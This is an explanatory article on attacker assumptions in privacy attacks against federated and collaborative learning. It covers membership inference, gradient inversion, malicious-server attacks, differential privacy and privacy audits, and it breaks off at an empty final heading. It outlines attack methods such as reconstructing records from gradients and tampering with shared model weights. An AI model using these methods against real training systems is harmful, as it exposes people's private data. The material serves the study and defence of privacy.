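# Strong and constrained attacker assumptions in research on privacy attacks against collaborative learning

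## Collaborative learning, privacy attacks and the parts of a threat model

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step to reduce the model's error on a set of examples. Usually, a company or laboratory gathers all the examples in one place before training. In collaborative learning, the parties exchange intermediate results of the training instead of the examples. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) uses the term for both federated learning, where a central server coordinates the work, and decentralised learning, where the parties exchange results directly with one another.

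McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. They called the participating devices clients, and what each client sends back an update. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. That may still be a lot, and researchers have since built attacks that extract facts about people, and sometimes whole records, from updates and from finished models. How well such an attack works depends on what the attacker can see, do and know in advance. A threat model is the set of assumptions about these capabilities and this knowledge.

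### One round of federated learning

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round of training into five steps. For a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word, the server first selects some of the phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. It sends them the model's current parameters and a training program. Each phone runs the program on the text its owner has typed, which produces an update. The server collects the updates and combines them. It then applies the combined update to the shared model. Training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds.

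The parties to this process come away with different things:

| Party | What it receives |
|---|---|
| A client | The shared model and the training program, in each round it joins |
| The server | Every client's update in every round, or only the sum of them if the system hides the individual ones |
| The other clients | The next version of the shared model, which carries the combined effect of all the updates |
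| Engineers and analysts | Successive versions of the model, possibly from several training runs |
| The eventual user | The finished model's predictions, or its parameters if the user takes full control of the device that holds them |

Clients do not see one another's updates, but a client can save the model from two consecutive rounds, subtract one version from the other and remove its own contribution. This leaves the aggregate of everyone else's updates, as Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) point out in *Threats to Federated Learning*. If only two hospitals take part, that aggregate is the other hospital's update.

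An update can take two forms, and McMahan and colleagues defined both. The simpler one, FedSGD, rests on the gradient: a list, with one number per parameter, of how quickly the error changes as that parameter changes. Client k computes the average gradient gₖ over its own data at the current parameters wₜ and sends it. The server then takes one step against the weighted average of these gradients,

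wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ,

where η is the step size, nₖ is the number of records client k holds and n is the total across clients. In FedAvg the client takes many such steps by itself before it reports. It works through its data in small batches, perhaps several times over, and sends the resulting parameters, or equivalently the total change; the server averages the results with the same weights. A client with 600 records that makes five passes in batches of 50 takes 60 steps per round. The purpose was to save communication, and in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It also changes what the server has to work with. A FedSGD update is one gradient, taken at parameters the server knows. The FedAvg update in this example blends 60 gradients, and the client computed 59 of them at parameters the server never saw.

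The threat model also depends on who the clients are. In the cross-device setting, they are phones or other personal devices, and Avent and colleagues estimate that there could be as many as ten billion of them. The server cannot address a particular device, and each device will probably take part in a given training job only once. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are some 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which the server can identify and include in every round. It can therefore collect a long series of updates computed from the same records. Organisations often keep the finished model among themselves, so attacks by other participants are more of a concern than in the cross-device setting, and attacks by the general public are less of one.

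Split learning, a related method, divides the model between the client and the server. The client runs the first layers on its data and sends their output to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradients the client needs to train its part.

### What attackers try to learn

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on than on new ones, so the simplest attack flags any record whose error falls below a threshold. If a clinic trained the model only on its HIV patients, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the similar example of a study of patients with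 a rare disease (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In federated learning, the attacker may also want to know whose data contained the record, which is harder to determine from a sum of updates than from a single update.

In property inference, the attacker tries to infer a trait that the model was not meant to predict. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, give the example of an attacker who tries to use a model trained to classify faces by gender to infer whether the people in the photographs wear sunglasses. Lyu and colleagues describe a more sensitive case, in which a participant detects the round when a particular person first appears in another participant's photos. This could expose a new relationship. The term also covers traits of a whole dataset, such as the share of a bank's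 customers who belong to some group.

Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's training data from the update it sent. McMahan and colleagues noted in their original paper that if a language model represents a text only by which words occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. On a phone keyboard, those words may include private messages and passwords. For more complicated models, the attacker has to search for data that would have produced the observed update.

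Model inversion works from the model itself, and in its classic form it produces a typical example of a class, not an actual record. The harm depends on the class. If a face-recognition model has one class per person, the typical example is a recognisable picture of that person, so an attacker who knows only a name can recover a face. If the class is "cat", the result reveals very little about anyone. Usage varies across the literature, and Mazzone and colleagues count gradient inversion as a kind of model inversion. The two need different defences, however, because hiding individual updates does not stop an attack on the finished model.

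### The six parts of a threat model

To say that an attack "works" is incomplete until one knows for whom. A full threat model specifies six things:

- Goal: what the attacker wants to learn, and about whom. Confirming one patient's membership is a different task from recovering any record at all.
- Position: where the attacker sits. Insiders are the server and the clients; outsiders include eavesdroppers on the network and people who use the finished model. Several parties may also collude.
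- View: what the attacker observes, such as individual updates, sums of updates, model parameters or predictions, and for how many rounds.
- Actions: whether the attacker only watches or also interferes, for instance by altering the model that the server sends out.
- Prior knowledge: what the attacker knows beforehand, including the training settings and any auxiliary data, meaning data from outside the system that resembles the training set.
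- Resources: what the attacker can spend on computing power, queries to the model, time and fake or compromised clients.

These parts are not independent. *Simple Yet Effective (2025)*, which studies data extraction from jointly trained language models, observes that an attacker's position and behaviour together determine whether they can reach gradients, parameters or local datasets. A privacy guarantee also means little unless these parts are specified. Avent and colleagues sketch a system whose stated level of protection holds against an attacker who watches everything on the server, controls up to a fixed fraction of the clients and cannot break the encryption. If the attacker controls more clients, the system may still protect its users, but less well.

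Researchers describe an attacker's access to the model as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker has all of the parameters and can run any computation on them, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has some of the parameters, as the server does in split learning. Ordinary federated learning gives every selected client white-box access, because the client needs the model in order to train it. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms more broadly. Their white-box attacker also knows the training data, and their grey-box attacker may have the whole model but not the data, or may hold data from the same distribution. Two papers can therefore use "grey-box" for quite different attackers, so it is better to list access and prior knowledge separately.

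The term "active" causes similar trouble because machine learning and cryptography define it differently. In machine learning, an active attacker influences the model during training so that it leaks more information, for example by training on specially crafted inputs. In cryptography, an active or malicious party departs from the agreed protocol, while a passive or honest-but-curious party follows it and tries to learn from the messages it receives. Mazzone and colleagues point out that an attacker can meet one definition of "active" without meeting the other. If a hospital adds fabricated patient records to its training set but follows the protocol correctly, it is active in the machine-learning sense. It may still be passive in the cryptographic sense, because a protocol can fix how the parties compute and communicate without checking that their data are genuine. A proof of security against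 honest-but-curious parties may therefore have to cover crafted inputs, whereas an experiment with a "passive" attacker in the machine-learning sense excludes them.

### Measuring and limiting leakage

Two rates measure how well a membership attack works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. If a test contains 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the attack flags 100 members and 10 non-members, its TPR is 10% and its FPR is 1%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an attack that flags everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 100%.

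Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of many clients' updates and nothing else about the individual ones. In one family of designs, each client adds random numbers to its update that cancel out when the server sums the updates. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government post in a series with NIST, classes this kind of protection as input privacy. Such protection does not limit what the sum, or the model trained from it, may reveal.

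Differential privacy addresses that second problem, output privacy, by adding calibrated randomness. It guarantees that, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any given outcome with one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller epsilon (ε) means more privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Federated systems can apply the same guarantee to everything one client holds, which is stronger than protecting a single record. If the server adds the noise after collecting the updates, the noise protects clients from people who later obtain the model, but not from the server.

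### Which attacker to assume

Researchers specify the six parts of a threat model in very different ways. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes a NIST challenge on genomic data in which a malicious server colludes with one of the clients, knows the training settings and holds auxiliary data. The paper calls this "a realistic worst case". *No More Guessing* (2026) also assumes a malicious server but gives it no auxiliary dataset. *GUIDE* (2025) assumes a server that follows the protocol, which the paper considers the more realistic assumption, but gives it data resembling the victim's.

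Regulators face the same difficulty. A European Union (2025) briefing on federated learning warns organisations not to presume that updates and trained models are anonymous, but it also expects that reconstructing the original data will often be impossible, and it leaves the question to case-by-case assessment. An evaluator has to choose which attacker to assume: the strongest anyone can describe, one with the limits that real attackers usually face, or one based on the particular system. A system that fails against the first attacker may pass against the second.

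## What published attacks assume about the attacker

A success rate from an attack paper applies only to the attacker the paper describes, and these attackers differ a good deal. Some can only query a finished model, others run the server, and one already knows half of the private records. Ten attacks published between 2016 and 2026 cover most of this range.

### Ten attacks and their attackers

Two of the ten target a finished model. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), the attacker can submit records and read the probability that the model assigns to each class. The attacker first trains shadow models, which imitate the target, on records the attacker chose. The attacker then uses their outputs on members and non-members of their training sets to train a classifier that tells the two apart, and applies it to the target.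 This requires data similar to the target's training data, and either the model's architecture and training algorithm or access to the commercial service that trained it. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use shadow models. Its attacker has the model's parameters and a pool of candidate records that contains the training set, and looks for the records whose gradients best add up to those parameters.

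Other attacks assume that the attacker takes part in the training. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes a participant who wants to see what a class of data looks like when only the victim has examples of it. The attacker trains a generator, a network that produces images, until the shared model classifies its output as that class, and then trains on these images under a false label. The victim's device has to learn finer distinctions to separate the two labels, so its updates reveal more. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues) describes a participant who uses property inference to learn whether the others' data has a certain property. The attacker computes practice updates from data with and without the property, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and applies it to the others' combined update.

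In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) ran membership attacks both as a participant and as the server, which receives each update separately. Their active attacker increases the shared model's error on a target record and checks whether training abruptly reduces it, as happens when a participant holds that record. The server can also isolate one participant from the others' updates, so that the participant's model retains more information about that participant's data.

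In the remaining five attacks, the server tries to reconstruct whole records. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a random input and label and adjust both until the resulting gradient is as close as possible to the one the client sent. *See through Gradients* (2021) also uses the mean and variance of the current batch, which batch-normalisation layers in many image models use to rescale the values passing through them. If the client reports these statistics, the server can search for images that match both the statistics and the gradient. *GUIDE* cleans up the noisy results of such searches with a denoising model, which the server trains on its own images.

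Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, and *No More Guessing* let the server choose the parameters it sends out. Both exploit a property of fully connected layers. If only one record in a batch activates neuron i, the layer's input for that record is exactly

x = (∂L/∂Wᵢ) / (∂L/∂bᵢ),

where L is the model's error and Wᵢ and bᵢ are the neuron's weights and bias. The server sets the parameters so that it can separate as many records as possible in this way.

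| Attack | Position | View | Actions | Auxiliary data | Training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | User of the finished model | Class probabilities | Queries only | Similar records, noisy versions of them, population statistics, or synthetic records made by querying the target | Central training; some targets heavily overfitted |
| Hitaj and colleagues | Participant | Shared parameters during training | Trains on fakes under a false label | None for the target class | Victim holds the whole class; digits and faces |
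| Melis and colleagues | Participant | Combined update of the others | Watches, or trains the model on an extra task | Records labelled with the property | 2 to 30 participants; FedSGD or FedAvg |
| Nasr and colleagues | Server or participant | Server: each update; participant: the shared model | Watches, raises the error on target records, or isolates a participant | Supervised version: half of the target's training records, plus non-members | Four participants, who report after each pass through their data |
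| Zhu and colleagues | Server, or a neighbour in decentralised training | One client's gradient | Watches | None | Untrained, altered model; small batches |
| *See through Gradients* | Server | One client's gradient and batch statistics | Watches | Dataset-wide averages if batch statistics are missing | One gradient per batch |
| *GUIDE* | Server | Individual updates | Watches | Images resembling the client's | Server knows the learning rate, batch size and number of local steps |
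| Golbari and colleagues | Anyone with the finished model | All parameters | None | Candidate pool that contains the training set | Central training; settings unknown to the attacker |
| Gong and colleagues | Server | Clients' gradients | Changes weights, keeps the architecture | No dataset, but the data must compress well | Large batches; model with a fully connected layer |
| *No More Guessing* | Server | Individual gradients | Changes weights, keeps the architecture | Only the range of each feature | One gradient over all of a client's records |

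Auxiliary data varies more than anything else in the table. The supervised attacker of Nasr and colleagues knows 15,000 of the 30,000 images a participant trains on and has to classify the rest. This knowledge contributed little. On finished models, they also tried an unsupervised attacker who has data that partly overlap with the training set but does not know which records are members. On one image classifier, this attacker was 75.0% accurate, compared with 75.1% for the supervised one. The largest gap across five models was about three percentage points. How implausible an assumption sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much the result depends on it.

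### A ranking of assumptions

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of gradient inversion, sorted the assumptions in this literature into six levels by how easily a real server could satisfy them:

- Level 0, basic information: the client's gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of records the client holds.
- Level 1, general priors: regularities that anyone can know. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, for example, so the attacker can penalise reconstructions that look like static.
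- Level 2, the data distribution: enough knowledge of the client's kind of data to train a generator. A server that knows its clients hold faces could use a public collection of portraits.
- Level 3, local training details: the learning rate, number of passes, batch size and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). One attack on FedAvg uses them to approximate the many steps behind an update.
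- Level 4, batch-normalisation statistics: the means and variances of the client's own batches.
- Level 5, malicious behaviour: tampering with the model or the protocol.

Du and colleagues consider levels 0 and 1 easy to satisfy. They call levels 2 to 4 strong because clients are not obliged to give the server any of this information, but acknowledge that a server can sometimes estimate or acquire it. They also object to level 4 because developers can easily replace batch normalisation.

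They regard level 5 as "over-assumed" because it lacks stealth. Some attacks insert a huge fully connected layer at the front of the model, and others overwrite a large share of its parameters. A client who inspected the model would notice either change, but clients have nothing to detect if the server only analyses what it receives.

### Where the ranking depends on the system

Attacks are hard to compare by level because the levels do not all measure the same thing. Levels 0 to 4 describe what the attacker knows, while level 5 describes what the attacker does. Any server that distributes the model can act this way, but it might not take the risk. *GUIDE* needs levels 2 and 3 but no misconduct, while *No More Guessing* needs level 5 but no sample of similar data. *No More Guessing* may be the more serious threat to a system whose clients hold unusual tabular records and never check the model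 they receive, even though its highest level makes it look less plausible.

The attacker may gain level 3 knowledge without extra effort. In the keyboard system from the previous section, the server itself sends out the training program, although Du and colleagues consider local training details typically unavailable to the server. In a consortium, the members often settle these details together. Hitaj and colleagues list the learning rate among the things participants agree on before training, along with the architecture, the labels and the share of parameters each will upload. The attacker can then calculate the number of local steps as EN/B, for E passes over N records in batches of B, since N already belongs to level 0. The server still does not know the order in which the client drew its records.

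Level 0 may be unattainable because it includes the individual client's gradient, which secure aggregation hides and which a FedAvg client never sends.

Whether level 4 is possible depends on the model and the software. A model without batch-normalisation layers has no such statistics to report. For models that have them, *See through Gradients* describes reporting them as a common requirement of distributed training. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) objects that the server gets the exact values only if clients agree to report them in every round, and that not every framework works this way. Averages over the whole dataset can be used instead and reportedly help about as much, but someone has to recompute them over all the data whenever the parameters change.

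The sharpest disagreement concerns level 5. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, call malicious servers and clients realistic. Their survey includes attacks that do not change the architecture, such as sending different models to different clients or enlisting fake devices to help attack a victim. Gong and colleagues partly accept the objection to malicious servers. They expect clients to reject or detect a change of architecture, so their server changes only weights and biases. They also point out that an intruder who briefly breaches the server could carry out the attack, which weakens the argument that an operator with a good reputation would not risk it. Clients can notice altered weights only if they check for them, and *No More Guessing* assumes that they do not check.

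Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reach a similar order by comparing what each type of attack needs beyond the update. They consider the plain search for matching data the most practical type, despite its weak results, because it needs nothing extra, although they do assume that the attacker can obtain the labels of the records. Other types need a trained generator, an auxiliary dataset or a malicious server. One type needs the victim's model to use the sigmoid, a smooth function that few modern image models apply between their layers. The six levels don't cover this requirement because it restricts the victim's model rather than the attacker.

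### How papers justify what they assume

Assumptions about what an attacker knows are best justified when they follow from the attacker's role. Hitaj and colleagues defend white-box access by arguing that sharing parameters is the purpose of collaborative learning. *GUIDE* justifies most of its server's knowledge in the same way, since a server that runs the training knows the model, the task and the basic settings.

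*GUIDE* gives two separate arguments for assuming that the attacker has images resembling the client's. First, suitable public datasets exist for several tasks, so a server attacking a face-recognition system could collect photos of other people. An evaluator can check this claim for a given system, and it will hold better for faces than for scans of a rare disease. Second, many earlier papers make the same assumption, some of them implicitly by using a generator trained on similar images. This shows that the assumption is common, but not that it is realistic.

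The availability of suitable data also depends on how specific the attacker's goal is. Melis and colleagues concede that data for a general property, such as the number of people in a photo, are easy to find, but that detecting a particular person requires other photos of that person.

*No More Guessing* avoids the problem by not using auxiliary data. The server has only the range of each feature, such as 0 to 100 for age. But the attack requires the server to tamper with the parameters and the client to compute a single gradient over all its records. It also takes several rounds to isolate individual records, so the batch must stay the same throughout.

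Golbari and colleagues also replace some assumptions with others. They criticise the leading shadow-model attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the training settings, that non-members come from the same distribution as members, and that the attacker knows what fraction of the candidates are members. Their own attack drops these assumptions but requires the model's parameters and a pool of records that contains at least part of the training set. In support, they note that many models have public weights and that data owners may want to know whether someone trained a model on their records. Such an owner can easily supply the pool, but an outsider attacking a hospital's model would first have to find the patients' records.

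### Assumptions hidden in the experiments

A threat-model section contains the assumptions that researchers recognised as assumptions. The design of the experiments also introduces others. Researchers usually disclose these, but a reader who compares only the threat models will miss them.

Zhu and colleagues present an attack that needs only the gradient and the model and can happen at any time during training. But all their experiments use randomly initialised weights, so they tested only the start of training. They also replaced the usual activation function with the sigmoid and removed the strides, which make a layer skip pixels, because the search requires a twice-differentiable model. Du and colleagues find similar conditions throughout the literature. A client typically puts all its data into one batch and takes one step, which gives the server a raw gradient, and the researchers often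 initialise or design the model in ways that make reconstruction easier. In contrast, *No More Guessing* states its assumption of a single full-batch gradient in the threat model.

The way researchers divide the data among participants can also favour the attacker. Melis and colleagues criticise the attack of Hitaj and colleagues for assuming that one participant holds every example of a class, and they know of no deployment where this is so. Their own experiments with more than two parties have a milder version of this problem, because only the target and the attacker hold data with the property the attacker is trying to infer. In the FedAvg test on faces, 80% of the target's photos show the person the attacker is looking for. Nasr and colleagues object that the membership attack of Melis and colleagues works only on models whose updates expose the words in a batch, and only with very small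 batches. But their own experiments give four participants equal, randomly drawn shares of one dataset, which are more uniform than the records of four real hospitals would be.

Membership experiments also make unstated assumptions. Shokri and colleagues test on equal numbers of members and non-members, and one of their image classifiers is right on only 20% of new images. That model is heavily overfitted, meaning it does far better on its training data than on new data, which makes members easier to identify. Shokri and colleagues offer several ways to obtain shadow data without real records, but *ML-Leaks* (2018) observes that most of their experiments draw the data from the target's own distribution. Golbari and colleagues make a similar point about later papers, which did not list a data pool containing the training set among their assumptions but, for technical reasons, used one to evaluate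 their attacks.

An attack can also inherit an assumption from the methods it builds on. The threat model of Gong and colleagues includes no auxiliary dataset, but to separate the records in a batch, they borrow a technique from an earlier attack that sorts records by a chosen feature, such as brightness, using a series of cut-offs. According to *No More Guessing*, that earlier attack requires prior knowledge of the data distribution, so an evaluator reproducing the newer one should find out how the server chooses its cut-offs.

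## The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Some researchers prefer to assume as few limits on the attacker as possible, because it is hard to list everything an experiment assumes about the attacker. Their attacker knows the training method, sees every intermediate model and may know every record except the target's. They argue that a person's privacy should not depend on an attacker's ignorance, and that a system which withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones. They do not claim that such attackers are common.

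### Reasons not to rely on an attacker's limits

Cryptographers design a cipher to stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, apply the same principle to machine learning. They assume the attacker knows the training algorithm and its settings, and they expect a motivated attacker to extract the parameters of a model that ships inside a product.

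Released information also cannot be recalled. A hospital cannot repair a model that others have already downloaded or take back an update that the server has stored. Meanwhile, attacks improve and outside data accumulate. OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository*, a catalogue of published attacks, runs from 2003 to 2025. One entry from 2023 describes how the confidentiality protections of the 2010 US census failed. The census tables had by then been public for over a decade. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), which tests whether an attacker can link a text to a person, requires recalibration whenever the attacker gets a new model or a new snapshot of the web.

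This argument is stronger for assumptions about what attackers know than for assumptions about what they do. A server that stored its clients' gradients in 2019 could have searched that year for images that would produce them, as Zhu, Liu and Han did. In 2025 it could have returned to the same gradients and cleaned up the results with a denoising model, as *GUIDE* does. But an attack that alters the model has to take place during training, so one invented later can't be used on a finished project.

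The failure of one attack is weak evidence of safety. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that attacks can disprove a privacy claim but cannot prove one, because someone may find a better attack.

### The attacker behind differential privacy

Differential privacy answers these concerns by defining privacy without reference to an attacker. Its limit must hold for every outcome and for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. It therefore holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and any outside knowledge, as *PLRV-O* (2025) explains. The limit also holds after any further processing of what the developer has released, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), so later attacks on the same release cannot break it.

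Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversary Instantiation* why the definition of differential privacy covers even bizarre datasets. Earlier privacy definitions depended on the data. Under k-anonymity, for example, a record counts as private if at least k records look alike. Such definitions often failed when each record had many attributes, and attackers could still extract sensitive information.

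The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each step, the trainer computes a separate gradient for each record in a batch and shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a fixed limit. The trainer then averages the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Without the limit, one extreme record could outweigh any fixed amount of noise.

The standard proof for DP-SGD combines the leakage of the individual steps, so it covers an attacker who sees the model after every step and can insert any gradient within the cap. Nasr and colleagues note that theorists granted these powers because they had no way to prove a tighter limit on leakage for deep networks when the attacker sees only the final model, not because the powers seemed plausible. No tighter limit can hold for every training setup. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites a specially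 built error function under which an attacker learns as much from the finished model as from the whole series of intermediate ones.

In federated learning, an ordinary client has some of these powers. It sees the intermediate models in the rounds it joins and can send back any update.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

If a company publishes the exact average salary of its ten employees, someone who knows nine of the salaries can calculate the tenth. The informed adversary of Balle and colleagues is in the same position with respect to a trained model. This attacker has:

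- every training record except the target;
- the released model's parameters;
- the training algorithm and its settings;
- optionally, side knowledge about the target, such as a set of similar records.

For logistic regression and similar simple models, the attack needs only algebra. Training ends at the parameters θ where the gradients of all the records add up to zero, apart from terms the attacker knows:

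Σᵢ ∇L(θ; zᵢ) + ∇L(θ; z) = 0,

where L is the error, the zᵢ are the known records and z is the target. The attacker computes the sum over the known records, which gives the target's gradient, and solves for the target itself.

Attacking neural networks requires more work. The attacker trains many models, each on the known records plus one substitute record, and then trains another network to reconstruct the substitute from a model's parameters. This network can then produce an image of the target from the released model's parameters. Balle and colleagues recovered recognisable images from classifiers of handwritten digits and of small colour photographs. Knowing the initial parameters helped considerably, but knowing the order in which the trainer used the records did not.

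They call this attacker powerful but unrealistic, and give two reasons for studying it. First, a defence that stops the informed adversary also stops anyone who knows less. Second, the same attacker is implicit in differential privacy, which compares two datasets that share every record but one. This attacker also shows why differential privacy needs randomness. If training always gave the same result, an informed adversary with two candidates for the missing record could train a model with each and see which one matched the real model.

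A system can do well even when tested against the informed adversary. In these experiments, DP-SGD prevented reconstruction even at values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference by the same attacker. How well a system does therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as the attacker's knowledge.

### How a privacy audit works

A privacy audit attacks a training algorithm to find out how large its true ε must at least be. In the standard version, the auditor proceeds as follows:

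1. Choose a dataset and a canary, an extra record whose presence the attack will try to detect.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh random noise each time.
3. Give each model a score, such as the negative of its error on the canary.
4. Guess that the canary was present whenever the score exceeds a threshold, and count the correct guesses and false alarms.
5. Convert the two rates into a lower bound on ε and compare it with the developer's claim.

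The TPR here is the share of models trained with the canary that the attack flags, and the FPR is the share of models trained without it that the attack flags. Both rates describe one record over many training runs, whereas an ordinary membership test covers many records and often a single model.

The conversion follows from the definition of differential privacy. "The attack flags the model" is one possible outcome, so its probability with the canary is at most e^ε times its probability without it, plus δ. This means TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, or

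ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If the TPR is 10%, the FPR is 0.1% and δ is close to zero, the lower bound on ε is ln(100), or about 4.6. A developer who claimed an ε of 2 would be wrong, because an ε of 2 allows a TPR of at most about 0.74% at this FPR. The same reasoning for models the attack does not flag gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), which is only about 0.1 here. Auditors report the larger of the two bounds.

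The calculation so far treats the measured rates as exact. Suppose they come from 1,000 models with the canary, of which the attack flagged 100, and 1,000 without it, of which the attack flagged one. If the true FPR were 0.5%, an auditor would still see at most one false alarm about 4% of the time. With no false alarms, the formula would give an infinite ε.

Auditors therefore replace the measured rates with confidence limits, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that are reasonably compatible with the counts. In this example, the limits at 95% confidence are about 8.2% and 0.56%, which lowers the bound from 4.6 to 2.7. Nasr and colleagues calculate that an audit with 1,000 trials cannot establish a bound above 5.60, even if the attack is always right.

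The choice of threshold can also bias an audit. Many auditors try several thresholds on the same scores and report the one that gives the highest bound, which favours thresholds that did well by luck. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 audits for each of several settings with a known true value. At a claimed confidence of 95%, the reported bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits, but in the worst setting it did so in 19.4%. One remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the scores and compute the bound on the rest.

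### Measured leakage for weak and strong attackers

Nasr and colleagues used audits to find out which of the attacker's powers matter. They trained models with DP-SGD and tested them against six attackers, ranging from one who can only query the finished model to one with every power the privacy proof allows.

| Attacker | Powers | Guaranteed ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Queries the finished model about an ordinary record | 4 (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 0.31 |
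| Static poisoning | Inserts a record designed to change the model | 1 to 10 | Higher than for API access |
| Intermediate models | Also sees the model after every step | 2 (shopping records) | 0.25 |
| Adaptive poisoning | Also changes the inserted record at every step | 2 (shopping records) | 0.37 |
| Gradient attack | Inserts a gradient instead of a record | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dataset attack | Also chooses all the other data and the training settings | 4 | 3.6 |

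With a guarantee of 4, the bound rises from 0.31 for the weakest attacker to 3.6 for the strongest. Confidence limits account for much of the weakest attacker's low result, since its true positive rate of 1.7% and false positive rate of 0.2% would give a point estimate of about 2.1. The attacker gained surprisingly little from access to the intermediate models and more from controlling what went into the training.

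The strongest attacker fills the dataset with examples that the untrained model already labels correctly and sets the learning rate to zero, so the model never learns. This removes the natural variation that would otherwise help hide the attacker's gradient. The privacy guarantee has to cover this attacker, even though no hospital would train a model this way.

Nasr and colleagues offer two interpretations of the 0.31 figure. Either DP-SGD protects people much better than the proof shows, or the attack is weak. The 3.6 result means that theorists cannot prove a much better guarantee for DP-SGD unless they restrict what the attacker can do. It does not show how much an attacker with API access could learn with a better method.

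### How far the gap has closed

Later audits measured privacy leakage close to the guaranteed limit under less artificial conditions. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) did so on ordinary datasets with an attacker who sees every update, as the server or a participant might in federated learning. Its method needed two training runs instead of thousands because it used the known distribution of the noise.

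In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) gave the attacker only the finished model but let the auditor choose the worst possible starting parameters. With a privacy guarantee of ε = 10, they measured a privacy loss of 7.21 for digits and 6.95 for photographs when training on 1,000 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 when training on the full datasets. In federated learning, the server normally chooses the starting parameters.

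Several of these audits chose their threshold with the flawed method. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the main experiments from six audits and recalculated the bounds. The first row below comes from an audit by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, which used a valid threshold from the start. The 2025 row comes from an audit by Cebere and colleagues.

| Year | Attacker sees | Attacker controls | Guaranteed ε | Original method | Best valid method |
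|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Final model | One inserted record | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| 2023 | Every update | Inserted gradients | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 2024 | Final model | One inserted record and the starting parameters | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| 2025 | Starting and final model | Inserted gradients | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |

The valid bounds for the audits with biased thresholds were 5% to 93% lower than the original ones, with the largest reductions where the guarantee was strong. Part of the reduction is because the valid methods are conservative. Even so, the attackers in the last two rows reach about 80% of the guarantee without seeing the individual updates.

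The experiments use different models and data, so small differences between the rows mean little. But hiding the intermediate models clearly does not stop an attacker with enough control over the training from getting close to the limit set by the guarantee. Similarly, in research reviewed in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, restricting attackers to the final model made little difference, but attacks were much weaker when attackers could not choose the data or interfere with training. The gap between attacks and the guarantee has closed for attackers who influence the training, but not for those who only observe its results.

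A change to the algorithm can reopen the gap between the provable privacy guarantee and the leakage that audits measure. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) periodically drop the most unusual records during training, such as those with very large gradients. The provable guarantee stays the same, but audits that insert records measure an ε of about zero. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean either that the algorithm leaks less than the theory allows or that existing audits miss some of the leakage. The results of the weak attacks of 2021 were ambiguous in the same way, and again only a better attack or a better proof can resolve the ambiguity.

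### The people whom averages hide

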